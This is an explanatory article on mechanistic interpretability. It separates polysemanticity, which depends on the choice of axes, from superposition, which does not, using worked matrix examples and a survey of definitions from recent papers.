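# Polysemanticity and superposition: which depends on the choice of axes and which does not

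## Features, directions and neurons

Polysemanticity and superposition are terms from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained neural networks. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. A layer is in superposition when it represents more properties than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, so readers usually meet the two ideas together, but they are distinct.

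### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector h. If the list has m entries, the layer has m dimensions, and one can picture h as an arrow in m-dimensional space. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector. Neuron 3 is the third number on the list, and its activation on a given input is whatever that number happens to be. (Usage varies a little. Elhage and colleagues typically keep the word for layers whose coordinates the architecture treats as special, while Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, apply it to any intermediate layer.)

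A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value for how strongly the property is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In image models, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to dog heads. The value of a feature can depend on the input in a very complicated way. For example, a simple sum over a text's letters can't determine whether it is in French. The way the layer stores the value is simpler. In the usual picture, each feature has a fixed vector in activation space, called its feature direction, and the layer adds that vector to h, scaled by the feature's value.

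### Reading h = Wf

With n features, put their values into a list f = (f_1, ..., f_n) and their directions w_1, ..., w_n side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The activation vector is then

h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + ... + f_n w_n.

W has m rows, one per neuron, and n columns, one per feature. Here is a layer with two neurons and two features:

| | "in French" | "mentions a dog" |
|---|---|---|
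| neuron 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| neuron 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each column is the direction that represents one feature in the layer's activations. The French column is (0.8, 0.6), so a French text that doesn't mention dogs, f = (1, 0), produces the activations h = (0.8, 0.6). Each row shows how one neuron responds to the features. Neuron 1's activation rises by 0.8 for each unit of the French feature and falls by 0.6 for each unit of the dog feature.

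A French text with a good deal about dogs might have f = (1, 2). Going by columns, h is 1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, 2.2). Going by rows gives the same result, since neuron 1 is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 and neuron 2 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Looking at neuron 1 alone could easily mislead someone. At f = (1, 4/3), the two features' contributions to neuron 1 cancel and its value is exactly zero, as it is for an English text about tax law. Both features are present in the layer, but the value of any single neuron is not enough to show this.

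### Inner products and right angles

The simplest way to recover a feature's value from h is to take the inner product of h with the feature's column, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For French, the inner product of (0.8, 0.6) with h = (−0.4, 2.2) is −0.32 + 1.32 = 1, which is the correct value. The same calculation with the dog column gives 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, also correct.

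The readout is exact because both columns have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles), so their inner product is zero: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are also orthogonal. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* points out that features would therefore all be orthogonal if each had its own neuron.

Suppose instead that the layer represents "mentions a dog" along (0, 1) and still represents French along (0.8, 0.6). The inner product of the two directions is now 0.6. An English text about a dog gives h = (0, 1). The text contains no French, but the readout along the French direction is 0.6, a false signal called interference.

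Features whose directions overlap can still be read out exactly. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector along which a layer writes a feature from the probe vector, which a reader uses to recover it. For the overlapping pair, the probe (1.25, 0) gives 1 on the French direction and 0 on the dog direction, and the probe (−0.75, 1) gives 0 on French and 1 on dog. For an exact readout, each probe must be at right angles to the other features' directions. In two dimensions, such probes exist for any two overlapping directions that do not lie along one line.

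### Two ways to change the axes

A rotation changes the axes but keeps every length and angle. It can be written as an orthogonal matrix R, a matrix whose transpose undoes it, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix (reflections are also orthogonal). For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) turns the plane clockwise by about 37 degrees. It sends the French direction from the first example, (0.8, 0.6), to (1, 0) and the dog direction, (−0.6, 0.8), to (0, 1). Both vectors still have length 1, and their inner product is still 0. An orthogonal matrix preserves the lengths and inner product of any two vectors u and v, because (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv.

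An invertible linear map is a linear change of axes that another linear map can undo. Rotations are invertible, but most invertible maps stretch or skew the space. For example, the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). The angle between the two vectors falls from 90 to 45 degrees, their inner product rises from 0 to 1, and the second vector's length grows from 1 to about 1.41. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) reverses all of these changes. By contrast, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) sends both axes to the same vector, and no later step can separate them.

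Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its vocabulary. They multiply every embedding h by a random invertible matrix M, and replace the weight matrix V that acts on the embeddings with VM⁻¹. The next step then computes (VM⁻¹)(Mh), which equals the original Vh. The model behaves identically on every input, but each coordinate of the embedding now means something different. This works only if the next operation is linear, which is not true of many layers.

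### Sparse features

A feature is sparse when its value is zero on most inputs. Few texts mention a dog, for example, and far fewer mention any particular village in Normandy. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Garg and colleagues instead cap the number of features that can be nonzero on any one input.

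Sparsity matters because features that rarely occur together rarely corrupt each other's signals. If two independent features are each present on 1% of inputs, both are present on only one input in 10,000. With a thousand such features, about ten would be present at a time. Sparsity here refers to the feature values in f, and h need not be sparse. In the two-neuron example, a single active feature changed the activations of both neurons.

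### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

Most of the relevant networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main parts of a transformer.

- The residual stream is a running vector, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), to which each component adds its output.
- An attention head carries information between tokens, by adding to one token's residual stream a weighted mixture of what it reads from others.
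- An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately: it maps the residual stream into a usually much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, to each coordinate, and maps the result back.

In a toy network, the experimenter makes up the inputs and can inspect W directly. In a language model, nobody knows the features or their directions in advance, so researchers have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and uses it to approximate a layer's activations as sums of a few directions. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions together, weighted by those strengths. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few directions at a time.

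### The linear representation hypothesis

Writing h = Wf assumes that features have fixed directions and combine by addition, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Discussions of both polysemanticity and superposition usually rely on it. An experimenter can observe a neuron firing for French and for dogs without assuming that features have directions, but reading a row of W or counting its columns requires assuming that W exists.

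*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. It found that a substantial fraction of the literature invokes the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. Sparse autoencoders are one tool that relies on the hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists with sparsity among the method's assumptions.

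The content of the linear representation hypothesis has also shifted. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's 2022 wording had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature occupies a single dimension. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so that two features together are represented by the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature by a longer vector. Olah thought the second claim was much more fundamental, because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions but would have to start over if features didn't add and scale in this way.

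The claim that features are linear has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers only some. As counterexamples to the strong version, Lee and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network (an older design that reads a sequence step by step) that stores token positions in nested shells. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) weakens the first counterexample by showing that such circles can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always answer that a nonlinear feature is not one of those it covers.

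Lee and colleagues would therefore tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They recount a case in which the result depended on the choice of feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes for "this piece is black" against "this piece is white" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. The activations represented the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is about as much as the evidence supports. That is enough to justify writing h = Wf, but any claim about the number of columns in W also depends on the hypothesis.

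### What counts as a feature

There is no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second requires a feature to be a property that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered about chemistry that chemists don't yet know. The third, which they preferred, defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Garg and colleagues use the first definition, treating a feature as a function from texts to numbers. This works well for proving theorems about storage but leaves open which functions a given model stores.

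*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word "feature" applied to single neurons, directions, the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder and the components of a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task), and attributes this variety to "genuine disagreement" over the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) clears up part of the confusion by distinguishing the content that a network represents from the vehicle that carries it. In h = Wf, f_i is the value of the content and w_i is its vehicle.

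The remaining disagreement over what counts as a feature affects both concepts. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, and a broad enough definition of "feature" would make the number of features arbitrarily large. Polysemanticity also depends on the definition, because somebody has to decide whether two things that activate a neuron are two features or one.

In the two-neuron layer, however, the features are settled, and neuron 1 responds to both French and dogs. If we rotate the axes by 37 degrees, it responds only to French, although both features keep their values and their directions stay at right angles. Is a neuron's response to several features a fact about the network, or about the axes we use to describe it?

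## Polysemanticity: a property of neurons in a given set of axes

Whether a neuron responds to several features depends on both the network and the choice of axes, because different axes give the same layer different neurons.

The term "polysemantic" comes from research on image classifiers. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, name Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 and Chris Olah and others in 2017 as perhaps the first to identify such neurons explicitly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a well-known case, neuron 4e:55 of the InceptionV1 classifier, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also explained that such neurons are a nuisance because, when one neuron with five meanings feeds into another, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. Neuroscientists call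 a similar phenomenon in the brain mixed selectivity, and Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, traces discussion of it to the 1960s.

### Rows with more than one sizeable entry

A neuron is polysemantic if its row of W has more than one sizeable entry and those entries correspond to unrelated features. It is monosemantic if its row has only one sizeable entry. Elhage and colleagues identified polysemantic neurons in their toy networks as those with more than one weight. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026), neuron j is likewise polysemantic if two or more of the entries W_{j,i} in its row are nonzero.

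The opposite extreme is a representation that Elhage and colleagues call basis-aligned. Every column of W is one-hot, meaning that it has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each feature lies along one neuron axis. If no two features share an axis, every neuron is monosemantic. But a layer can have only monosemantic neurons without being basis-aligned. For example, a layer with three neurons might represent French along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and dogs along (0, 0, 1). Each row of W has one nonzero entry, so all three neurons are monosemantic, but the layer is not basis-aligned because French is spread over two neurons.

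Elhage and colleagues also define a partially basis-aligned representation, in which every column is sparse. Each feature then uses only a few neurons, but a neuron can still help represent many features. In one of their toy networks, with ten features and five neurons, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons when the features were very sparse. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for each feature to have its own. If each does, every column has two sizeable entries and every row has four.

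### How large is sizeable?

Training hardly ever produces weights of exactly zero, so almost every neuron would be polysemantic if every nonzero weight counted. Any practical definition therefore needs a cutoff, which can determine whether a neuron is classed as polysemantic. For example, if a neuron has the row (1, 0.3, 0.05) and an entry counts when it is at least 1% of the largest one, the neuron responds to three features. With a 10% cutoff it responds to two, and with a 50% cutoff it responds to one and is monosemantic.

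The entries also depend on the units of the features. If someone measures "mentions a dog" on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its column must shrink by a factor of ten to produce the same activations, so an entry of 0.3 becomes 0.03. Comparing entries along a row therefore makes sense only if the features share a scale, such as a maximum value of 1.

Even then, a cutoff can leave out small entries that have a large combined effect. Suppose a row has one entry of 0.5 and a hundred entries of 0.05, and the features are independent and have equal variance. Together the small entries contribute as much to the neuron's variance as the large one, because 100 × 0.05² = 0.5² = 0.25. With a cutoff of 20%, the neuron would still count as monosemantic.

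### Which features are unrelated?

No entry of W shows whether two features are related. InceptionV1 has some neurons that detect dog heads facing left, others that detect dog heads facing right, and later neurons that respond to both. If left-facing and right-facing heads are separate features, each of these later neurons has two sizeable entries in its row. Olah and colleagues still treat them as detectors of one thing, a dog head in any pose. They call any feature that responds to several cases "multifaceted", and use "polysemantic" only for those whose cases are unrelated.

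It is harder to judge whether a neuron is polysemantic when it responds to words. Researchers have labeled neurons polysemantic for firing on both the financial and the river sense of "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared between the senses of a word encode the word form itself. These neurons were also 6 percentage points worse at distinguishing word senses than neurons that favor one sense. A neuron that detects the string "bank" has a single meaning, even if its inputs use the word in different senses.

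### Rotating the axes by 45 degrees

Start with a layer that represents French on neuron 1 and dogs on neuron 2. W is the identity matrix, and both neurons are monosemantic. Shi and colleagues use a 45-degree rotation of such a layer to separate polysemanticity from superposition. Multiplying W by the rotation matrix R gives

| | "in French" | "mentions a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
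| neuron 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

where 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded. Both neurons now respond to both features, with equal strength. A French text with f = (1, 2), which used to produce the activations (1, 2), now produces (−0.71, 2.12).

The rotation preserves all the information in the layer. Each column still has length 1, and the inner product of the two columns is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Multiplying the new activations by Rᵀ recovers the original ones, apart from rounding: 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 2.12 = 1 for French, and −0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 2.12 = 2 for dogs. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses are "a property of the coordinate system".

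In Elhage and colleagues' basic toy network, a rotation of this kind doesn't affect the output either. The network multiplies h by the transpose of W, so its output depends on W only through WᵀW, the table of inner products between W's columns, which rotation doesn't change. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes polysemanticity as a consequence of changing the basis. Nonlinear functions give the neuron axes a special role in many layers, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these axes need not match the feature directions, because the architecture determines the axes and training determines the directions.

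The definition of polysemanticity needs a fixed list of features as well as fixed axes. If the list rotates along with the axes, W becomes the identity again and the rotated neurons count as monosemantic. Neuron 1 then responds to the single feature "French minus dog", and neuron 2 to "French plus dog". Elhage and colleagues' objection to "cat plus car" applies here too, and sparsity offers some support for it. If French and dogs each occur independently on 1% of inputs, "French minus dog" is nonzero on almost 2%, so the original list describes the same inputs with fewer nonzero values.

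### Changes that preserve polysemanticity

Reordering the neurons only reorders the rows of W. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its row by a constant, so each entry keeps its size relative to the largest entry in that row. Neither change makes a monosemantic neuron polysemantic, or vice versa.

Reordering and rescaling are the only invertible linear changes of axes that never make a monosemantic neuron polysemantic. In a layer with one feature per neuron, where W is the identity, applying an invertible matrix M makes the new W equal to M. The new neurons are all monosemantic only if each row of M has a single nonzero entry, and an invertible matrix of that form can only reorder and rescale the axes.

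If we ignore entries below a cutoff, both neurons can stay monosemantic under small rotations. After a rotation by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the smaller entry in each row is tan θ times the larger. With a cutoff of 10% of the larger entry, both neurons stay monosemantic up to about 5.7 degrees. They are also monosemantic within about 5.7 degrees of 90 degrees, where the features have swapped neurons. Both neurons are polysemantic at about 87% of the angles between 0 and 90 degrees.

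A random rotation mixes the features far more thoroughly in a wide layer than in a narrow one. With 1,000 features on 1,000 neurons, a typical neuron ends up responding to about 700 features at more than a tenth of the strength of its largest response.

Rescaling can change the angles between features. Doubling neuron 1 in the 45-degree example changes the columns to (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), which lowers their inner product from 0 to −1.5. The feature directions are no longer orthogonal, although both neurons are as polysemantic as before.

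### How researchers judge a neuron

Without access to W, researchers judge a trained model's neurons from their activations. As Black and colleagues describe, they usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for distinct groups. One InceptionV1 neuron found this way responds to dog noses and metal poles, and possibly boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. InceptionV1 is a convolutional image model. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains that a "neuron" in a convolutional network is a filter that outputs a map across the image, so a researcher has to reduce the map to one number before ranking images.

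The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may show only part of what it responds to. In the rotated layer, neuron 1 computes 0.71 × (French − dog), so its strongest examples are French texts without dogs. Someone reading them would probably call it a French neuron and miss its equally large negative response to dogs.

In automated explanation, a language model does this reading. It writes a short explanation from texts that strongly activate the neuron, and a score measures how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations. Chan reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. But a low score is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because the neuron may instead respond to one thing that is hard to describe briefly, or follow no recognizable pattern.

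Selectivity scores use a formula instead of a description. One version is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is a neuron's average activation on the class of inputs that excites it most and b is its average activation on all other inputs. Suppose half the inputs are French texts without dogs and half are English texts about dogs, with each feature at strength 1 when present. Before the 45-degree rotation, neuron 2 averages 1 on the dog texts and 0 on the French ones, so its score is 1. After the rotation, it averages 0.71 on both, so its score is 0.

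All of these methods start from a single coordinate of h, so they take the axes as given. They would work equally well for any other direction u, with the inner product of u and h replacing the neuron's activation. Chan reports that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues compared individual neurons with random combinations of neurons in vision models and found the individual neurons no easier to interpret.

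### Sleek things and entropy

Perhaps the neuron for cats and cars detects one property they share, such as sleekness. If so, its row has one sizeable entry, and the neuron is monosemantic. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, explains how to test this. A sleekness neuron should also fire for snakes and ferrets, while a neuron for cats and cars should not. The site reports that researchers have run experiments like this and found that the neuron fires only for cats and cars, but it doesn't name any of the experiments.

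Olah and colleagues provide more direct evidence from feature visualization, which adjusts an image to increase a neuron's activation, so that whatever appears in the image helps make the neuron fire. For neuron 4e:55, the images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler common feature. This is strong evidence against sleekness as the common feature, but weaker evidence against shared properties in general, since people may not recognize a property they have no concept for.

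A comment under Chan's post describes how this could happen. A model monitors a thermodynamic system, and one direction in its activations tracks the system's estimated entropy. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics notices that the activation tends to rise when the system gets warmer, and sometimes when two separated gases mix. Warmth and mixing look unrelated, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

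The mistake could be convincing because mixing and heating can raise entropy by the same amount. When equal amounts of two ideal gases mix at the same temperature and pressure, their entropy rises by k ln 2 per molecule, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Heating helium at constant volume from 300 to about 476 kelvin raises its entropy by the same amount per molecule. If the entropy direction lies along a neuron axis, a researcher whose list of features contains "warm" and "mixed" will see two sizeable entries in the neuron's row, but only one if the list contains "entropy" instead.

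As with the snakes and ferrets, a further case can distinguish the two interpretations. When an ideal gas expands into an empty chamber of equal size, it neither warms up nor mixes with anything, but its entropy again rises by k ln 2 per molecule. An entropy neuron would respond to this expansion, while a neuron for warmth and mixing would not. But a researcher without the concept of entropy has little reason to try the experiment.

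Chan had thought of such cases as computations that mix "natural" concepts, because people derive entropy instead of observing it, but agreed that the observer's lack of a concept was more central. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* raises the same problem for ordinary language. English has no word for the Iranian concept of *tarouf*, a form of ritual politeness, so English speakers need several words to describe it. The post suggests that, to a Persian speaker, those English words might be the ones that look polysemantic.

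## Superposition: more features than dimensions in any axes

A change of axes alters every row of W but not the number of columns. If a layer with two neurons represents three features, it still does so after any rotation, and the three directions can never all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Researchers agree that this is superposition, but they have defined the term in several ways, and some very small layers are in superposition under one definition but not another.

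### Combinations that cancel

Under Elhage and colleagues' formal test, a linear representation is in superposition if WᵀW, the Gram matrix of inner products between the columns of W, is not invertible. This happens exactly when some weighted sum of the columns is zero, that is, Wc = 0 for a list of weights c that are not all zero. (If WᵀWc = 0, then cᵀWᵀWc, which is the squared length of Wc, is also 0.) Adding c to the feature values then leaves the activations unchanged.

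With more features than dimensions, some nonzero combination of features c always produces zero activation, because Wc = 0 is a set of m equations in n unknowns. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colors. It puts red along (1, 0), green along (−0.5, 0.87) and blue along (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of red, green and blue doesn't change the activations. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activations as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), and white has the same activations as black. If every input contains at most two of red, green and blue, each possible mixture has its own activation vector.

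The test compares n, the number of features, with the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions that the feature directions span. This rank can be lower than the layer's dimension. For example, the same three color directions still cancel if they lie in a plane inside a ten-dimensional layer, even though three is less than ten.

### Dropped features

Under a literal reading of the invertibility test, a layer that drops a feature also counts as superposed. For example, a layer with one neuron and W = [1, 0] stores French but not dogs. Its Gram matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and is not invertible, even though French shares the layer's only dimension with no other feature.

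Elhage and colleagues' own example of a network without superposition fails in the same way. It has 20 features and five hidden dimensions, gives one dimension to each of the five most important features, and drops the other 15. Its Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal for those five features and zeros everywhere else, so it has rank 5 and isn't invertible.

The test must therefore cover only the features that the layer represents. Elhage and colleagues judge this by the length of a feature's column, which in their networks is about 1 for a represented feature and 0 for a dropped one. Deleting the zero columns leaves W = [1] in the small example and a five-by-five identity Gram matrix in the larger one, so neither counts as superposition.

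In trained networks, few columns are exactly zero, so this repair needs a cutoff, which makes the count depend partly on the axes again. An invertible change of axes never turns a nonzero column into zero, so it preserves the number of nonzero columns. But it can shrink a column from length 1 to length 0.01, so the number of columns longer than 0.1 is guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations.

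### Overlap and recovery

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* defines a chosen set of features as being in superposition when two conditions hold. First, each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set. Second, a single decoder, which may be any function of h, must recover every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. R² is 1 minus the decoder's mean squared error divided by the feature's variance, so it is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's mean.

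The definition handles dropped features correctly, because a zero column overlaps nothing. But it applies to sets of features, not to whole layers. Suppose a layer stores French and dogs in opposite directions on neuron 1, and "is a recipe" alone on neuron 2. The layer has three features in two dimensions, but the recipe feature overlaps neither of the others, so the full set fails the overlap condition and only French and dogs can be in superposition.

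Other definitions combine these conditions differently. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, require more features than dimensions, at least one overlapping pair, and approximate recovery. Ivanitskiy and colleagues require only a decoder that recovers which features are present, not their strengths. They prove that if the feature directions are spread out evenly enough, a decoder can usually do this when on the order of m/log n features are present at once.

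### Two features in one dimension

The smallest layer in superposition has one neuron and two features. If W = [1, −1], then h = f_1 − f_2, so the French feature raises the activation and the dog feature lowers it. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal. The inner product of the two columns is −1, and adding the same amount to both features leaves h unchanged.

Shi and colleagues work out how well a decoder can recover the two values when each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Their nonlinear decoder estimates French as ReLU(h) and dogs as ReLU(−h).

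| French, dog | h | decoder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The decoder is wrong only when both features are present, which has probability p². The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.89 when p is 10%, and 0 when p is 50%.

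A linear decoder does much worse on sparse features. The variance of h is twice the variance of f_1, and the covariance of f_1 and h equals the variance of f_1, so their squared correlation is 1/2. That is the highest R² any linear decoder can reach, no matter how rare the features are. When p is 1%, the best linear estimate of French is 0.01 + h/2. This estimate is 0.51 instead of 1 for a French text without dogs, and −0.49 instead of 0 for an English text about a dog. A researcher who tried only linear probes might well conclude that the layer had lost half the information.

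*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this non-linear superposition, and uses "linear superposition" for features that a linear decoder can recover. More features than dimensions can be in linear superposition if they are strongly correlated. In the extreme case, suppose two features always have the same value and W = [1, 1]. Then h is twice that value, and h/2 recovers both features exactly, so the overlap helps. The paper reports a similar effect in autoencoders that compress lists of the words in a passage, where "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". It also reports on networks trained on 12 features with correlations arranged in a circle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU networks arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would, and with six to ten they arranged them in antipodal pairs.

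The recovery condition makes superposition depend on the data as well as on W. When p is 50%, h = 0 is equally likely to mean that both features are present or that neither is, so no decoder can get an R² above 0.5. With a tolerance of 5%, the antipodal pair is in superposition when the features are rare but not when each is present half the time. Under the invertibility test, it is in superposition in both cases.

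Sparsity also affects whether it is better to store both features or only one. If a layer stores French exactly and the decoder always outputs 0 for dogs, the average total squared error is p. The antipodal layer with its ReLU decoder has an average total squared error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 50%. At p = 1%, it is 50 times smaller. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, the networks either dropped one feature or stored both, depending on sparsity and the features' relative importance, and the switch between these solutions was abrupt.

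### What survives a change of axes

People often call superposition "basis-free", which can mean unchanged by rotations or unchanged by any invertible map. An invertible map A turns W into AW. If A is a rotation, the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between columns, stays the same. If A stretches or skews the space, the inner products change, but the same linear combinations of columns still sum to zero, because AWc = 0 exactly when Wc = 0.

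Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements of representations by the changes that preserve them. Applied to W, their scheme looks like this:

| Change of axes | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| any invertible linear map | the number of nonzero columns, the rank of W, and which combinations cancel |
| a rotation combined with uniform scaling | all of these, plus angles and orthogonality |
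| a rotation | all of these, plus lengths and inner products |

Every invertible linear map A also preserves the best possible recovery, since a decoder can first apply A⁻¹ and then proceed as before. The new decoder is linear if the original was. However, only rotations, with or without uniform scaling, are sure to preserve the overlap condition.

Features can have non-orthogonal directions without being in superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents French along (1, 0) and dogs along (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is 0.5, and the Gram matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Its determinant is 0.75, so it is invertible, and the layer is not in superposition by Elhage and colleagues' test. The layer also has no more features than dimensions.

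But the pair meets both conditions in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. The directions overlap, and the probes (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15) recover both features exactly. (That paper assumes more features than dimensions at the outset, so strictly the example needs a third feature, which the layer can simply drop.)

If the two probes are the rows of a matrix A, applying A to the layer moves French to (1, 0) and dogs to (0, 1), up to rounding. The two directions are now orthogonal, so the pair no longer meets the overlap condition, although the layer holds the same information as before. No invertible matrix can make the three color directions orthogonal. The three vectors still add up to zero after any such matrix is applied, and nonzero orthogonal vectors never add up to zero.

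A later step can avoid interference in the 60-degree pair by using the right probes, but no probes can do this for the antipodal pair. I would reserve "superposition" for representing more features than there are dimensions, and call the 60-degree pair overlapping.

### Which inner product?

A change of axes that skews the space matters only if something in the network fixes the angles between vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that nothing fixes them in the last step of a language model. In that step, the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λᵀγ). If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, the products λᵀγ don't change, so the probabilities don't either. Training depends on these vectors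 only through the probabilities, so it doesn't favor the original angles over the new ones.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal, which they call a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. The choice between English and French is separable from the choice between male and female, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. It is not separable from the choice between English and Russian. They estimate the causal inner product from the covariance of the word vectors, and report that in the language model LLaMA-2 it reflects the meanings of concepts better than the ordinary inner product does.

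Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this estimate makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. The estimate amounts to whitening, a linear map that makes the word vectors vary equally in all directions. After whitening, words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. The same near-orthogonality appeared for made-up categories that grouped toasters, penguins and jelly, and even for the concepts of a model with random, untrained word vectors. Two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value. The objection doesn't affect the argument that training doesn't determine the angles, but it means that orthogonality after whitening is poor evidence about what a model has learned.

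The same freedom exists inside attention heads, which compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors by inner products. Yao and colleagues point out that applying an invertible map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys can change the angles between keys without changing the model's output. They accept that the angles are a fact about one trained set of weights, but anyone generalizing from those angles has to show that they are stable across training runs.

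However, no choice of inner product can remove superposition. Every inner product is the ordinary dot product applied after some invertible linear map, and no such map can make more than m nonzero directions mutually orthogonal in m dimensions. An exact causal inner product is therefore impossible if a model represents more than m mutually separable concepts in m dimensions.

### The least possible overlap

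When n exceeds m, the directions must overlap by a minimum total amount. If every column of W has length 1, the squared inner products of all pairs of different columns add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair twice.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the rank of W is at most m. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m each, giving m(n/m)² = n²/m. The diagonal contributes n, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least n(n − m)/m.

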